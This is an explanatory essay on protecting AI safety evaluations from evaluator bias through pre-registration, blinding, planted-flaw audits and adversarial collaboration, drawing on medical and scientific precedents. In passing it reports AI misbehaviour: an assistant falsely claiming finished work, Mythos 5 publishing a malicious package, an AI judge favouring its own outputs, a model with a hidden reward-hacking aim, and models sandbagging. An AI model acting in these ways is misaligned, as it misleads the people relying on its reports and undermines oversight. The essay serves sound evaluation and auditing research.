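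Comparing studies from the same years avoids some of the problem. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens did this for psychology in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). They compared ordinary papers with registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the researchers know the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44 percent of 71 registered reports and 96 percent of 152 ordinary papers.

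A gap that large is hard to explain without some selective analysis or publication in the ordinary papers. But the gap overstates the effect of registration, because researchers chose which format to use. Some may have chosen registered reports for ideas they doubted, and over half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies. Even in those that tested something new, the data supported only about half of the hypotheses.

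Ordinary pre-registration, in which researchers only file a plan, has a much weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker et al., 2024) compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that had no registered plan. The pre-registered studies had larger samples but did not report fewer positive results or smaller effects.

These two findings probably differ because reviewers of a registered report can reject a vague plan, and the journal has promised to publish the results even if they are disappointing. A researcher who files a plan alone can leave it vague, and may still find that journals prefer successful results.

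Researchers also depart from their plans without saying so. In *Comparing dream to reality* (2021), Claesen and colleagues checked 27 pre-registered studies against their plans. Only two had followed the plan completely. One disclosed every departure, and nine disclosed none. The undisclosed changes often concerned sample sizes, exclusions and statistical analysis, and allegiance could influence the result through any of these.

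Medical investigators often change a registered trial's main outcome after the trial starts. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that such changes were associated with reporting a statistically significant result. Some of the changes must have had innocent reasons, but registration does little good unless someone compares the first version of the trial's entry with the last.

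### Writing a usable plan

Pre-registration seems most likely to help when the plan is specific, someone checks the report against it, and the results will be published whatever they are. The table shows what a plan for the hospital's evaluation could contain.

| Part of the plan | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does the assistant tell staff that it has done something it hasn't? |
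| System | Exact model version, instructions, tools and settings |
| Sample | 400 tasks drawn at random from 2,000, one run each; no further runs after anyone reads a transcript |
| Effort | Two people spend three weeks trying 60 listed ways to provoke a false report, with 300 attempts each |
| Exclusions | Only runs whose logs show a tool failure before the assistant's first action; someone who hasn't read the transcript decides |
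| Grading | A violation is a false statement that information in front of the assistant contradicts; two people grade each transcript and mark unclear cases "ambiguous" |
| Decision rule | Pass if the interval lies wholly below 5% with every ambiguous case counted; fail if it lies wholly above 5% with none counted; otherwise "unresolved" |
| Wording | One sentence for each of the three outcomes |
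| Publication | All counts appear within 60 days, even if the evaluation stops early |
| Changes | A dated log gives each change, the reason, and who had seen results by then |

Under this decision rule, the hospital's result is "unresolved". Counting only the clear cases gives an interval that starts at 1.7 percent, and counting every ambiguous case as well gives one that ends at about 11 percent. More transcripts wouldn't help if the proportions stayed the same, because the two rates would still be 3 and 8 percent. The evaluator would have to find out what happened in the ambiguous cases, perhaps by restarting the assistant from those points with clearer evidence, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Until then, the hospital knows that its decision depends on how it treats half-true reports, which is more useful than a pass or a fail.

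A plan doesn't stop an evaluator from choosing favourable rules in advance. Ruth can guess that a lenient grading rule will help the developer whatever the transcripts contain, and she could register one in good faith. Pre-registration works better for choices whose effect nobody can predict, such as which of two reasonable statistical models to use. When the effect is predictable, the commissioner should set the rule, or at least ask the evaluator to justify it before testing begins. Graders who don't know the developer can reduce the problem further.

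The plan should also record what each evaluator expects to find. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected AI to speed up Anthropic's research substantially. If so, the estimate of about 2 is less likely to reflect a prior belief, although people can still hope for a result they don't expect. Dated forecasts would let readers check claims like this one.

A developer that reads the plan for an AI evaluation can train its system to pass the test, a problem that heart trials don't have. To prevent this, the evaluator can keep the plan private and publish only its hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from the file. Changing a single word of the plan produces a different hash, so when the evaluator releases the plan with the results, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the plan hasn't changed. But an evaluator could file hashes for several plans and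 later reveal only the most convenient one, so the commissioner should keep a list of every hash filed.

Honest evaluators sometimes need to change the plan, for example when a developer replaces the model halfway through. They then have to show what changed. METR did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. It published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, with an appendix that described the differences.

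### Keeping open-ended probing separate

Much of the most important evidence about AI systems comes from behaviour nobody planned to look for. No reasonable plan would have included the possibility that Mythos 5 would publish a malicious package to a real software repository. An evaluation limited to its plan could miss the worst behaviour.

Cotra made a stronger version of this argument in September 2026, writing that companies' safety claims are usually too imprecise to verify or disprove. On this view, outside investigators should work more like scientists in a new field, inventing hypotheses about risk and looking for many kinds of evidence, then publishing that evidence so that readers can judge it. METR partly did this when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, explaining its methods but not releasing its prompts or code.

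Open-ended work also needs protection from allegiance, because someone who checks enough behaviours will probably get a false alarm. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 unrelated behaviours, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. An evaluator who distrusts the developer can put that alarm at the top of the report, while one who likes the developer can dismiss it as chance and leave it out.

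The usual solution is to explore in one set of data and test in another. The hospital's evaluator could read 100 transcripts with no fixed rules, looking for anything odd. If the assistant seemed to misreport its work more often toward the end of the day's tasks, the evaluator would write that down as a prediction, define how to count it, and then open the other 300 transcripts. The report would present the first 100 as exploration and the other 300 as a test. The evaluator should also decide in advance how long to explore, since otherwise an evaluator who has found nothing may keep looking until something turns up.

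Evaluators need fresh data to claim how often something happens, but not to claim that it can happen. If an assistant deletes a patient's record once during open-ended probing, and the logs confirm it, the evaluator should report the deletion even if the plan didn't cover it and the assistant behaves well in a second run.

Some investigations, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, can't separate the two stages because there is only one company and one history to study. The next best option is to report every reasonable analysis instead of only the favourite. METR did this for one important assumption by publishing a range of 1.1 to 2.9, which tells readers much more than "about twice as fast" alone.

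### Thresholds that developers can revise

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe what the company will do when a model reaches them. These resemble pre-registered decision rules because the developer states in advance what would count as dangerous. Unlike in a good trial plan, though, the same company usually writes the threshold, measures the model, decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and can change the threshold.

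As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and AI is a plausible cause. The current policy took effect in July 2026. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the following month, lists updated thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. In that report, Anthropic judged that it had not yet met the research threshold. In early November, the company warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment, read that assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

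Anthropic reached the same conclusion soon afterwards, though on different grounds. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus of 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A document dated the day before had described its newest model, Mythos 5.2, as not meeting the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the company's future.

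The threshold usefully obliged Anthropic to take a public position on a specific question and gave critics a text to argue from. But the word "expect" leaves much to the company's judgment. Anthropic could have based its August verdict on future models too, and outsiders can't tell whether it changed its expectations between August and November or only its reading of the rule.

The November statement also isn't simply an admission against interest, because investors may like to hear that a company's research is speeding up, and leaving a known risk out of a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. A company may have quite different reasons for saying it has passed the threshold in a prospectus than in a risk report.

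Banning revisions would be a mistake, because early thresholds are often poor. METR had criticised Anthropic's February argument for overlooking acceleration short of full automation, and the July threshold measures acceleration. Revisions are dangerous when they come just before the old rule would constrain the company. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. The company may have had good reasons, but when the timing is that close, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change corrects the rule or just makes it easier to meet.

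The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stating this condition in advance is better than making an unannounced change, but it also means that the least careful developer can loosen the rules for the others.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, with a justification. The law doesn't delay the change itself, so a company can still change a rule and release a model under the new version on the same day.

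A threshold would work more like a commitment if any change to it applied only to models that the developer had not yet tested. Under this rule, if the hospital raised its limit from 5 to 10 percent after seeing a rate of 8 percent, the assistant would still fail, and the looser limit would apply only to the next one. For a year after any change, the developer could also report each model's result under both the old and new thresholds. Auditors could check this in the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028, provided they compare the model with the framework in force when testing began rather than the one on the company's website when the audit starts.

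## Blinding the evaluator

A dated plan stops Ruth from changing the grading rules once she has seen the results, but she still knows whose assistant she is grading. **Blinding** withholds information that could trigger an evaluator's allegiance, such as the developer's name.

Most evaluations involve testers who interact with the system, graders who score what it did, analysts who turn the scores into results, and authors who write the verdict. The table shows what a commissioner can realistically hide from each.

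| Information | Testers | Graders | Analysts | Authors of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Rarely | Often, if someone edits the transcripts | Yes | For a first draft |
| Model version | Sometimes | Usually | Yes | For a first draft |
| Expected result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until they have written down their own view |
| Other evaluators' opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until they have written down their own view |

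It is easy to forget to hide the expected result from graders. A grader who hears that a new version is much safer than the last may find fewer violations in it, even if they have no feelings about the developer. Blinding also works badly when one person does several jobs in an evaluation, since someone who has tested a system for a week can't then grade its transcripts blind.

### Two answers from medicine

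Some medical trials use two sets of assessors, one that knows which treatment each patient received and one that doesn't. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) found 21 trials in which both sets judged the same outcome, mostly in the same patients. Most outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36 percent (a ratio of 0.64, interval 0.43 to 0.96).

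Reclassifying 3 percent of the patients in a typical trial would have removed that bias. Suppose 100 patients receive a new treatment and 100 the old one, and blinded assessors count 40 failures in the first group and 50 in the second. The odds ratio is (40/60)/(50/50), or 0.67. If unblinded assessors count six of the 40 failures as successes, it falls to 0.52. In the hospital's evaluation, 3 percent would be 12 of the 400 transcripts, enough to double the 12 clear violations and push the assistant over the 5 percent limit.

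A companion review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013), covered 16 trials that used rating scales. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations, or 68 percent, though the confidence interval ran from 14 to 230 percent.

The two reviews are weaker evidence about loyalty. The researchers rated how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial, as a rough proxy for wanting the treatment to work, and involvement did not predict the bias. They could easily have missed a link with so few trials. But the reviews show only that knowing who received the treatment biases assessors, and merely expecting the treatment to work could cause that bias.

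Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, took a different approach and found no average effect. Their study, known as MetaBLIND, compared trials that used blinding with trials of similar treatments that did not. In 397 trials with subjective outcomes, the ratio for unblinded assessors was 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18). Hróbjartsson was also an author, and the team wrote that the result surprised them, so it is unlikely to reflect what they hoped to find.

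The reviews of double-assessed trials provide better evidence of cause, because both assessments cover the same patients and differ mainly in what the assessors knew. In some trials, though, the blinded assessors judged photographs while the unblinded ones saw the patient. Few investigators have patients assessed twice, and those who do may do it mainly where they already suspect bias, so the 36 percent figure may be too high for ordinary trials.

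MetaBLIND covers a much wider range of trials, but unblinded trials differ from blinded ones in many other ways. They may, for example, enrol a broader mix of patients and supervise treatment less closely. If those differences make the treatment look weaker while unblinded assessors make it look stronger, the two effects could cancel out. Some supposedly blinded assessors also work out who received which treatment, which would shrink any difference between blinded and unblinded results.

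Later work hasn't settled the matter. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three reviews of double-assessed trials and found a ratio of 0.86 (interval 0.81 to 0.92). Comparisons between trials gave a similar ratio, 0.82, but with low certainty. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 drug trials and found no difference with blinded assessors (1.00, interval 0.94 to 1.07), although results did differ when patients or clinicians knew the treatment.

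A typical effect of 10 or 15 percent would fit most of this evidence, including the edge of MetaBLIND's interval. Hiding a name from graders has few drawbacks, so an effect of that size justifies it when grading is subjective, though it would not justify hiding information that graders need.

### When reviewers see a famous name

In peer review, the hidden information is the maker's name, as it often would be in AI evaluation. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, had a finance journal send out a paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same university. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw neither. (Both men also helped to write the study.)

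| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% |
| None | 48% |
| Smith | 23% |

The group that saw no name provides a neutral comparison, which the forensic experiment with prosecution and defence experts lacked. Comparing the other groups with it shows that the famous name helped the paper and the unknown one hurt it. These 313 reviewers had all accepted an invitation without a name, so the names couldn't have influenced who agreed to review.

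Few of the reviewers can have known Smith personally, so the gap probably reflects Smith's reputation rather than friendship. Reputation is some evidence of quality, since a laureate's papers may be better on average, but a name should add far less than 42 points when reviewers have the whole paper to read. Evaluators might give the same benefit of the doubt to an AI developer known for caution.

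Real review systems don't always show so much bias. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) summarises a field study of submissions to a conference on judgment and decision making. Anonymous and named review differed little in reliability or validity. Anonymity narrowed the gap for Asian first authors, but women and early-career applicants scored slightly worse under it. Disagreement between reviewers had by far the largest effect, and blinding does nothing to reduce it. A commissioner who can't afford both might do better to pay for a third evaluator than for elaborate blinding.

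### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists often hide the answer from themselves while they decide how to calculate it. The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab measured how fast particles called muons wobble in a magnetic field. The team timed the wobble with a clock whose exact rate only two people outside the collaboration knew. Team members could look for faults, discard bad data and compare separate analyses, but they couldn't tell whether their answer agreed with theory. In 2021, once they had agreed on the analysis, they opened the envelope containing the clock's rate, used it to calculate the final result and published that result.

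An AI evaluator can use the same procedure. If the evaluation compares several assistants, a data manager replaces their names with randomly assigned letters. The analyst decides which data to exclude and which statistics to use, writes down the final method, and only then learns which assistant each letter stands for.

When there is only one assistant, the manager can hide the total instead. In the hospital's evaluation, the manager could add a secret number of invented violations to the analyst's spreadsheet. If the number were 13, the analyst would see 25 violations in 413 rows, or about 6 percent, without knowing whether the true rate was above or below 5 percent. After the analyst had settled on a method, the manager would remove the invented rows and rerun the analysis, which would show 12 violations in 400 rows, or 3 percent.

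Blind analysis helps with problems that a pre-registered plan did not cover. If the analyst finds that the assistant's tools crashed in 30 runs, deciding whether to exclude those runs is much safer when nobody can see which choice would let the assistant pass. But the method protects only the analysis from bias, so if the graders were lenient, the result will still be lenient.

### Judging first and learning the context later

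In 2004, FBI examiners matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with them. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners had partly reasoned backwards from Mayfield's clear prints, finding features in the blurred Madrid print that weren't there.

Forensic scientists have developed a safeguard called **sequential unmasking**. The examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene and records what it shows before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner must then give a written reason for any change to that record. Necessary information that is unlikely to bias the judgment comes early, and a suspect's confession comes last or not at all.

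For the hospital's ambiguous transcripts, the stages could be:

1. An editor removes the names of the developer and the model, along with anything the developer has said about the behaviour.
2. The grader decides whether the assistant made a false report, then records the reason and a level of confidence.
3. The grader reads the assistant's instructions and settings, which may show that it had no access to the missing file, and can revise the grade with a reason.
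4. The grader learns who the developer is and reads its explanation. Any further change goes in a separate column.

Suppose the grader counts nine of the 20 ambiguous transcripts as violations after the third stage but only four after the fourth. Including the 12 clear cases, the violation rate falls from 5.25 to 4 percent, and the assistant passes. The developer's explanation may be right, but readers can see that the pass depended on it and can check the five transcripts whose grades changed.

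Pardasani and Singh propose a version of blinding for AI judges. Before the judge is told which model wrote an answer, it publishes a hash of its score on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can quietly edit. This proves that the score came before the official disclosure, but not that the judge didn't already know which model wrote the answer. Leaving the score in an ordinary file with a trusted third party would prove the same thing.

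### Removing a model's identity

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) blinded its AI judges more thoroughly than most evaluations do. In August 2026, the researchers ran nine models on 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial research assistant. Three AI judges then scored all 1,602 runs from 0 to 10. The researchers replaced folder names with codes, deleted model and company names from the text, and withheld the price per token, which could have identified the developer. The judges saw the request, the final answer, a log of the model's actions and the files it had produced.

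GPT-5.6 Sol still favoured itself. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's quality, it scored its own runs 0.83 points too high compared with the other two judges, about twice the 0.42-point gap between first and second place. It ranked itself first and gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 6.40, while the other judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first, with averages of 8.15 and 8.29. Grok 4.5, the other judge that was also a contestant, favoured itself by only 0.11.

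K-Bench shows that blinding can leave a bias large enough to decide the winner. It doesn't show how much the blinding helped, because Brueckner and colleagues had no group of judges who could see the models' names. The remaining bias fits the medical study, in which naming the models hardly changed the judges' preference for their own answers. No human scored the runs, so GPT-5.6 Sol could be right about Claude Opus 5, but then it would be an odd coincidence that the judge that disagreed most also gained most from disagreeing.

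### Recognising a model from its writing

A grader may be able to identify the developer from the text alone. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI models one story, news article or opinion piece at a time and asked who had written it, without listing candidates. The texts were by 34 models from 11 developers.

| Judge | Right developer, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right developer, texts from the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
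|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Deleting names does almost nothing to hide the three largest developers from the best AI judges, but it hides the version much better. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. So a commissioner could still use an AI judge to assess whether a new version behaves better than the last without revealing which is which.

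Rewriting responses only partly hides which model wrote them. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple statistical program could identify which of eight models wrote a response 81 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. After another model had paraphrased the responses and the researchers had stripped out formatting, capitals and punctuation, accuracy was still 56 percent. Paraphrasing also destroys evidence, because a grader judging whether an assistant misled someone needs the assistant's exact words.

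Testers are even harder to blind, because they can ask the system questions. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports a test of ten models under code names. The test identified all ten from their one-word answers to between 93 and 96 questions, and eight from their answers to the best 20.

There is much less evidence on how well people recognise models, though an evaluator who uses one every day probably knows how it tends to respond. The simplest check is to have graders guess the developer after each transcript. With four equally common developers and 100 transcripts, a grader would get about 25 right by chance. If a grader gets 60 right, the report shouldn't call the grading blind. Reports should also explain how they hid the names. Medical trials don't always explain their blinding. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found that all 18 trials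 with assessor-rated outcomes reported blinding the assessors, but five did not say how.

Writing style can also expose an evaluator who wants to stay anonymous. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could identify who wrote 55 percent of 15,136 confidential reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. A developer could likewise identify who wrote an unsigned report criticising it, at least if that person had published a lot online. Promises of anonymity may therefore do little to protect a harsh evaluator's future contracts.

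Embedded evaluators can't be blind to the developer, since they work in its offices, but they can give part of the grading to outsiders. For example, the METR team inside Anthropic could choose transcripts by a fixed rule, remove the names, mix in transcripts from other companies' models and send them all to outside graders. Anthropic would have to agree to release its transcripts, and the graders might recognise Claude, but they wouldn't have colleagues at Anthropic to disappoint. Embedded evaluators can also stay blind to the expected result by writing down their own estimate of a risk before reading the developer's.

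### Testing evaluators with planted flaws

Blinding is meant to prevent bias, but it doesn't show how good an evaluator is. Organisers can check that with a **planted-flaw test**, in which they build a known defect into the system and see who finds it. Physicists have tested themselves this way. In September 2010, a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations, which search for gravitational waves, secretly added a fake signal to the data. Their colleagues analysed it for months and drafted a paper before learning in March 2011 that the signal was fake.

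The best-known AI example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting errors in the software that scores a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these errors from invented documents. It learned, for example, that the software overrates recipes containing chocolate, and it put chocolate in unsuitable recipes. Four teams who didn't know the aim had three days to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

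The result suggests that access matters a great deal, though with only four teams it is hard to separate the effect of access from that of skill. The test also did not measure false alarms, because every team examined the same flawed model, so an evaluator who calls every system deceptive would pass.

Later that year, Anthropic gave the same model to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13 percent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42 percent. AISI then ran a test that included models without planted flaws. One group trained five models, some of which deliberately did worse than they could, and a second group couldn't reliably identify those. Methods that looked inside the models sometimes raised false alarms. A clean report from evaluators who would miss most planted flaws should give a developer little reassurance.

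None of these tests measured allegiance, but a small change would let them. The organisers would plant a flaw in some systems and not in others. Evaluators would first record any ties to two developers, then examine several systems presented as the work of each, with the developer's name chosen at random for each evaluator and system. If evaluators with friends at one developer found fewer flaws under its name than under the other, and evaluators without ties showed no such difference, loyalty would be the likely cause.

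The sound systems are essential for interpreting the results. Suppose evaluators report a problem in these proportions of cases:

| Stated developer | Flawed systems | Sound systems |
|---|---|---|
| One the evaluator likes | 50% | 20% |
| A rival | 70% | 40% |

The name on a system changed how readily evaluators called it flawed, but hardly changed how well they could tell flawed systems from sound ones. They caught more of the flawed systems under the rival's name, but they also raised twice as many false alarms, and the gap between how often they flagged flawed and sound systems was 30 points under both names. The higher detection rate therefore need not mean that they worked harder on the rival's systems. Hiding the name might reduce this bias, while longer investigations would do little to correct it.

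Evaluators have to believe what they are told about who developed the model, which is difficult when models are so recognisable. But Desai and colleagues found that the three best judges attributed at least 89 percent of texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Organisers could therefore plant a flaw in Kimi K3 and present the model to some evaluators as Moonshot's and to others as an unreleased Claude model. They would have to supply transcripts instead of the model itself, since evaluators might be able to identify it by asking a few dozen questions. They would also need the evaluators' consent to some deception, and would have to tell them the truth before anyone published anything about Claude.

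The experiment would need about 95 examinations of flawed systems under each name to have the usual 80 percent chance of revealing a drop in the detection rate from 60 to 40 percent. If each evaluator examined two flawed systems under each name, that would require about 48 evaluators, or somewhat more because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. At three days per examination, the flawed systems alone would take a total of 576 working days. Giving evaluators ready-made files that take an afternoon to read would make the experiment feasible, but it would test only how they interpret evidence, not how hard they look for it.

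## Working with opponents and rival evaluators

Hiding a developer's name does little when the people who know a system best already know who made it. A commissioner can instead accept that evaluators have loyalties and choose evaluators whose loyalties differ. In an **adversarial collaboration**, people who expect opposite results design one study together and agree in advance which results would support each side. Rivals can also evaluate the same system separately, which takes less coordination.

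Pre-registration alone doesn't stop Ruth from using her lenient grading rule, since a registry will accept it. *Keep your enemies close* describes a similar problem in psychology, where open-science rules don't stop researchers from choosing definitions that protect their favourite theories. In the joint version, Omar also has to sign the plan, so he will probably object to the rule before anyone uses it.

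### The procedure

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped develop adversarial collaboration and wrote the first version of its protocol, which appears in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). The paper presented the method as new, but an *Erratum* (2001) later acknowledged that Latham, Erez and Locke had already done something similar. Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock now promote the method through the Adversarial Collaboration Project, which helps scholars who disagree run such studies.

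For the hospital's assistant, the steps could look like this:

1. Ruth and Omar each describe the other's position until the other accepts the description. Ruth thinks the assistant's doubtful reports are careless summaries. Omar thinks it claims to have finished work even when it can see that it hasn't. Clark (2022), in *Why and How to Collaborate with Adversaries*, advises continuing until everyone agrees on what the disagreement is.
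2. They choose an arbiter they both trust, who collects the data and keeps control of it.
3. They agree on a test and write down which results would change their minds. The arbiter will rerun the 20 ambiguous tasks with a plain list of the files the assistant has opened in front of it. Ruth predicts at most three false reports, and Omar at least ten. Four to nine would count for neither.
4. Each may propose one further experiment, because whoever dislikes the first result will think of an objection to it.
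5. They publish together by a fixed date, with separate comments of limited length on whatever they still dispute. If one of them walks out, the arbiter can publish with the other and explain what happened.

The third step matters most. If the assistant makes 12 false reports, Ruth can still complain that the list was badly formatted, but readers will see that formatting didn't worry her when she made her prediction.

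### What joint tests have achieved

Kahneman's own dispute with Ralph Hertwig illustrates what the method can do. People who read about Linda, a former student activist, often judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought they were matching Linda to a stereotype. Hertwig thought some of them read "bank tellers and feminists" as including everyone in either group, and he predicted that the error would vanish if they estimated numbers of people and the wording was clearer. The two men agreed to test the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description.

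| What else the students had to estimate | Who proposed this version | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and are" feminists | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One other group of people | Both, jointly | 24.6 | 40.2 | Yes |
| Nothing | Hertwig | 21.4 | 21.8 | No |
| Five other groups, ranked first | Kahneman | 14.3 | 22.8 | Yes |

Each follow-up experiment supported the view of the man who had proposed it. If they had worked separately, each could have published a sound experiment that refuted the other. Together they found that the result depended on whether students had other groups to compare, which neither had predicted. Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only part of the explanation, and Kahneman conceded that his own account failed under some conditions. They still disagreed about why. Kahneman later used "People don't change their minds" as the motto of a lecture on the method.

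For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 answered. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and the rest said it was complicated. Most rated the work better than their other research, and nobody rated it worse. Twenty-seven would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions. Serious conflict was rare, perhaps because arbiters worked to prevent it. Some arbiters had to move the two sides into separate email threads.

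No one surveyed said that the results favoured their opponent, and several said that their opponent should have changed more than they did. Allegiance may therefore have affected how people interpreted the results, even though both sides had agreed on the test. The survey also probably makes adversarial collaboration look better than it is, since nobody from an abandoned project replied and two of the survey's three authors promote the method. The authors do admit that they know of no project in which one side openly conceded a thorough defeat.

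The most elaborate joint test so far compared two theories of consciousness. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is located mainly in networks at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, it arises when the brain broadcasts information widely, with a large role for the prefrontal cortex. Proponents of both theories worked with neutral researchers, known as the Cogitate Consortium, to register predictions and pass-or-fail criteria. The neutral teams then collected and analysed the data without the proponents.

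*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) reports results from 256 people who looked at pictures while their brain activity was recorded. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony at the back of the brain while a picture stayed on the screen, but the researchers didn't find it. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was missing. Insensitive instruments are a poor explanation for the missing burst, because they detected responses to the vanishing picture in other parts of the brain.

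The consortium declined to name a winner. Each side added its own interpretation to the paper, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that supporters of the workspace theory have also published their own reading of the data. Still, each theory has now failed a specific test that its supporters had endorsed in advance, a result that critics working alone could hardly have obtained. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate project that will test both theories in monkeys and mice.

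### Trials balanced for allegiance

Psychotherapy researchers use opponents more simply, by putting advocates of each therapy in charge of delivering it, so that both treatments get committed teachers. This addresses differences in skill as well as bias, because neither therapy does worse from having only a sceptic to supervise it.

A German trial of treatments for social anxiety included experts in two rival therapies at each of five universities. Each university had one clinic for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and another for psychodynamic therapy, which explores the feelings and conflicts behind symptoms. National Elf Service's *CBT versus psychodynamic psychotherapy for social anxiety disorder* reports response rates of 63 percent for CBT and 58 percent for psychodynamic therapy at the end of treatment. After two years, the rate was 69 percent for both. The confidence intervals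 at two years run from the low fifties to 84 percent, so a moderate difference could still exist.

Balanced trials can also show that one treatment is clearly better. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy or Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy* (2014), 44 percent of patients with bulimia had stopped binging and purging two years after starting CBT, compared with 15 percent of those in psychoanalytic therapy, even though CBT lasted only five months and psychoanalytic therapy lasted two years. The developers of the psychoanalytic treatment ran the trial with a developer of the CBT treatment, so supporters of psychoanalytic therapy can't easily blame the result on a hostile investigator.

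In *Effect of exposure-based vs traditional cognitive behavior therapy for fibromyalgia*, each protocol's main author supervised its therapists and tried to build their allegiance to it. But a different Swedish institution delivered each therapy. Although the researchers matched the two groups of therapists for competence and experience, any remaining difference between the institutions would look like a difference between the treatments.

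A review team can also balance its members' allegiances. In *Psychodynamic Therapy*, Steinert, Munder and colleagues tested whether psychodynamic therapy works as well as established treatments. Their team included representatives of both psychodynamic therapy and CBT.

Someone comparing two AI assistants could borrow this design by letting each developer's engineers choose the prompts and tools for their own system. Neither developer could then claim that a rival had set its system up badly. The arbiter would have to cap the time and money each team spends and keep the test tasks secret. The comparison would show the systems at their best, so a hospital without such engineers might get much worse results.

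### Sceptics and worriers on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the worried experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

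According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, opinions moved very little.

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI more capable than humans at most economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
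| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Both groups changed their estimates by a fifth of the starting value, which was five percentage points for the worried group and 0.02 points for the sceptics. Many participants said that the project's arguments weren't what had moved them.

The project was better at identifying what the two groups disagreed about. They had similar expectations about how capable AI would become and fairly similar ones about eventual harm. They differed mostly about how soon the harm would come and whether it would include extinction or collapse. They also disagreed about how much weight to give theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted.

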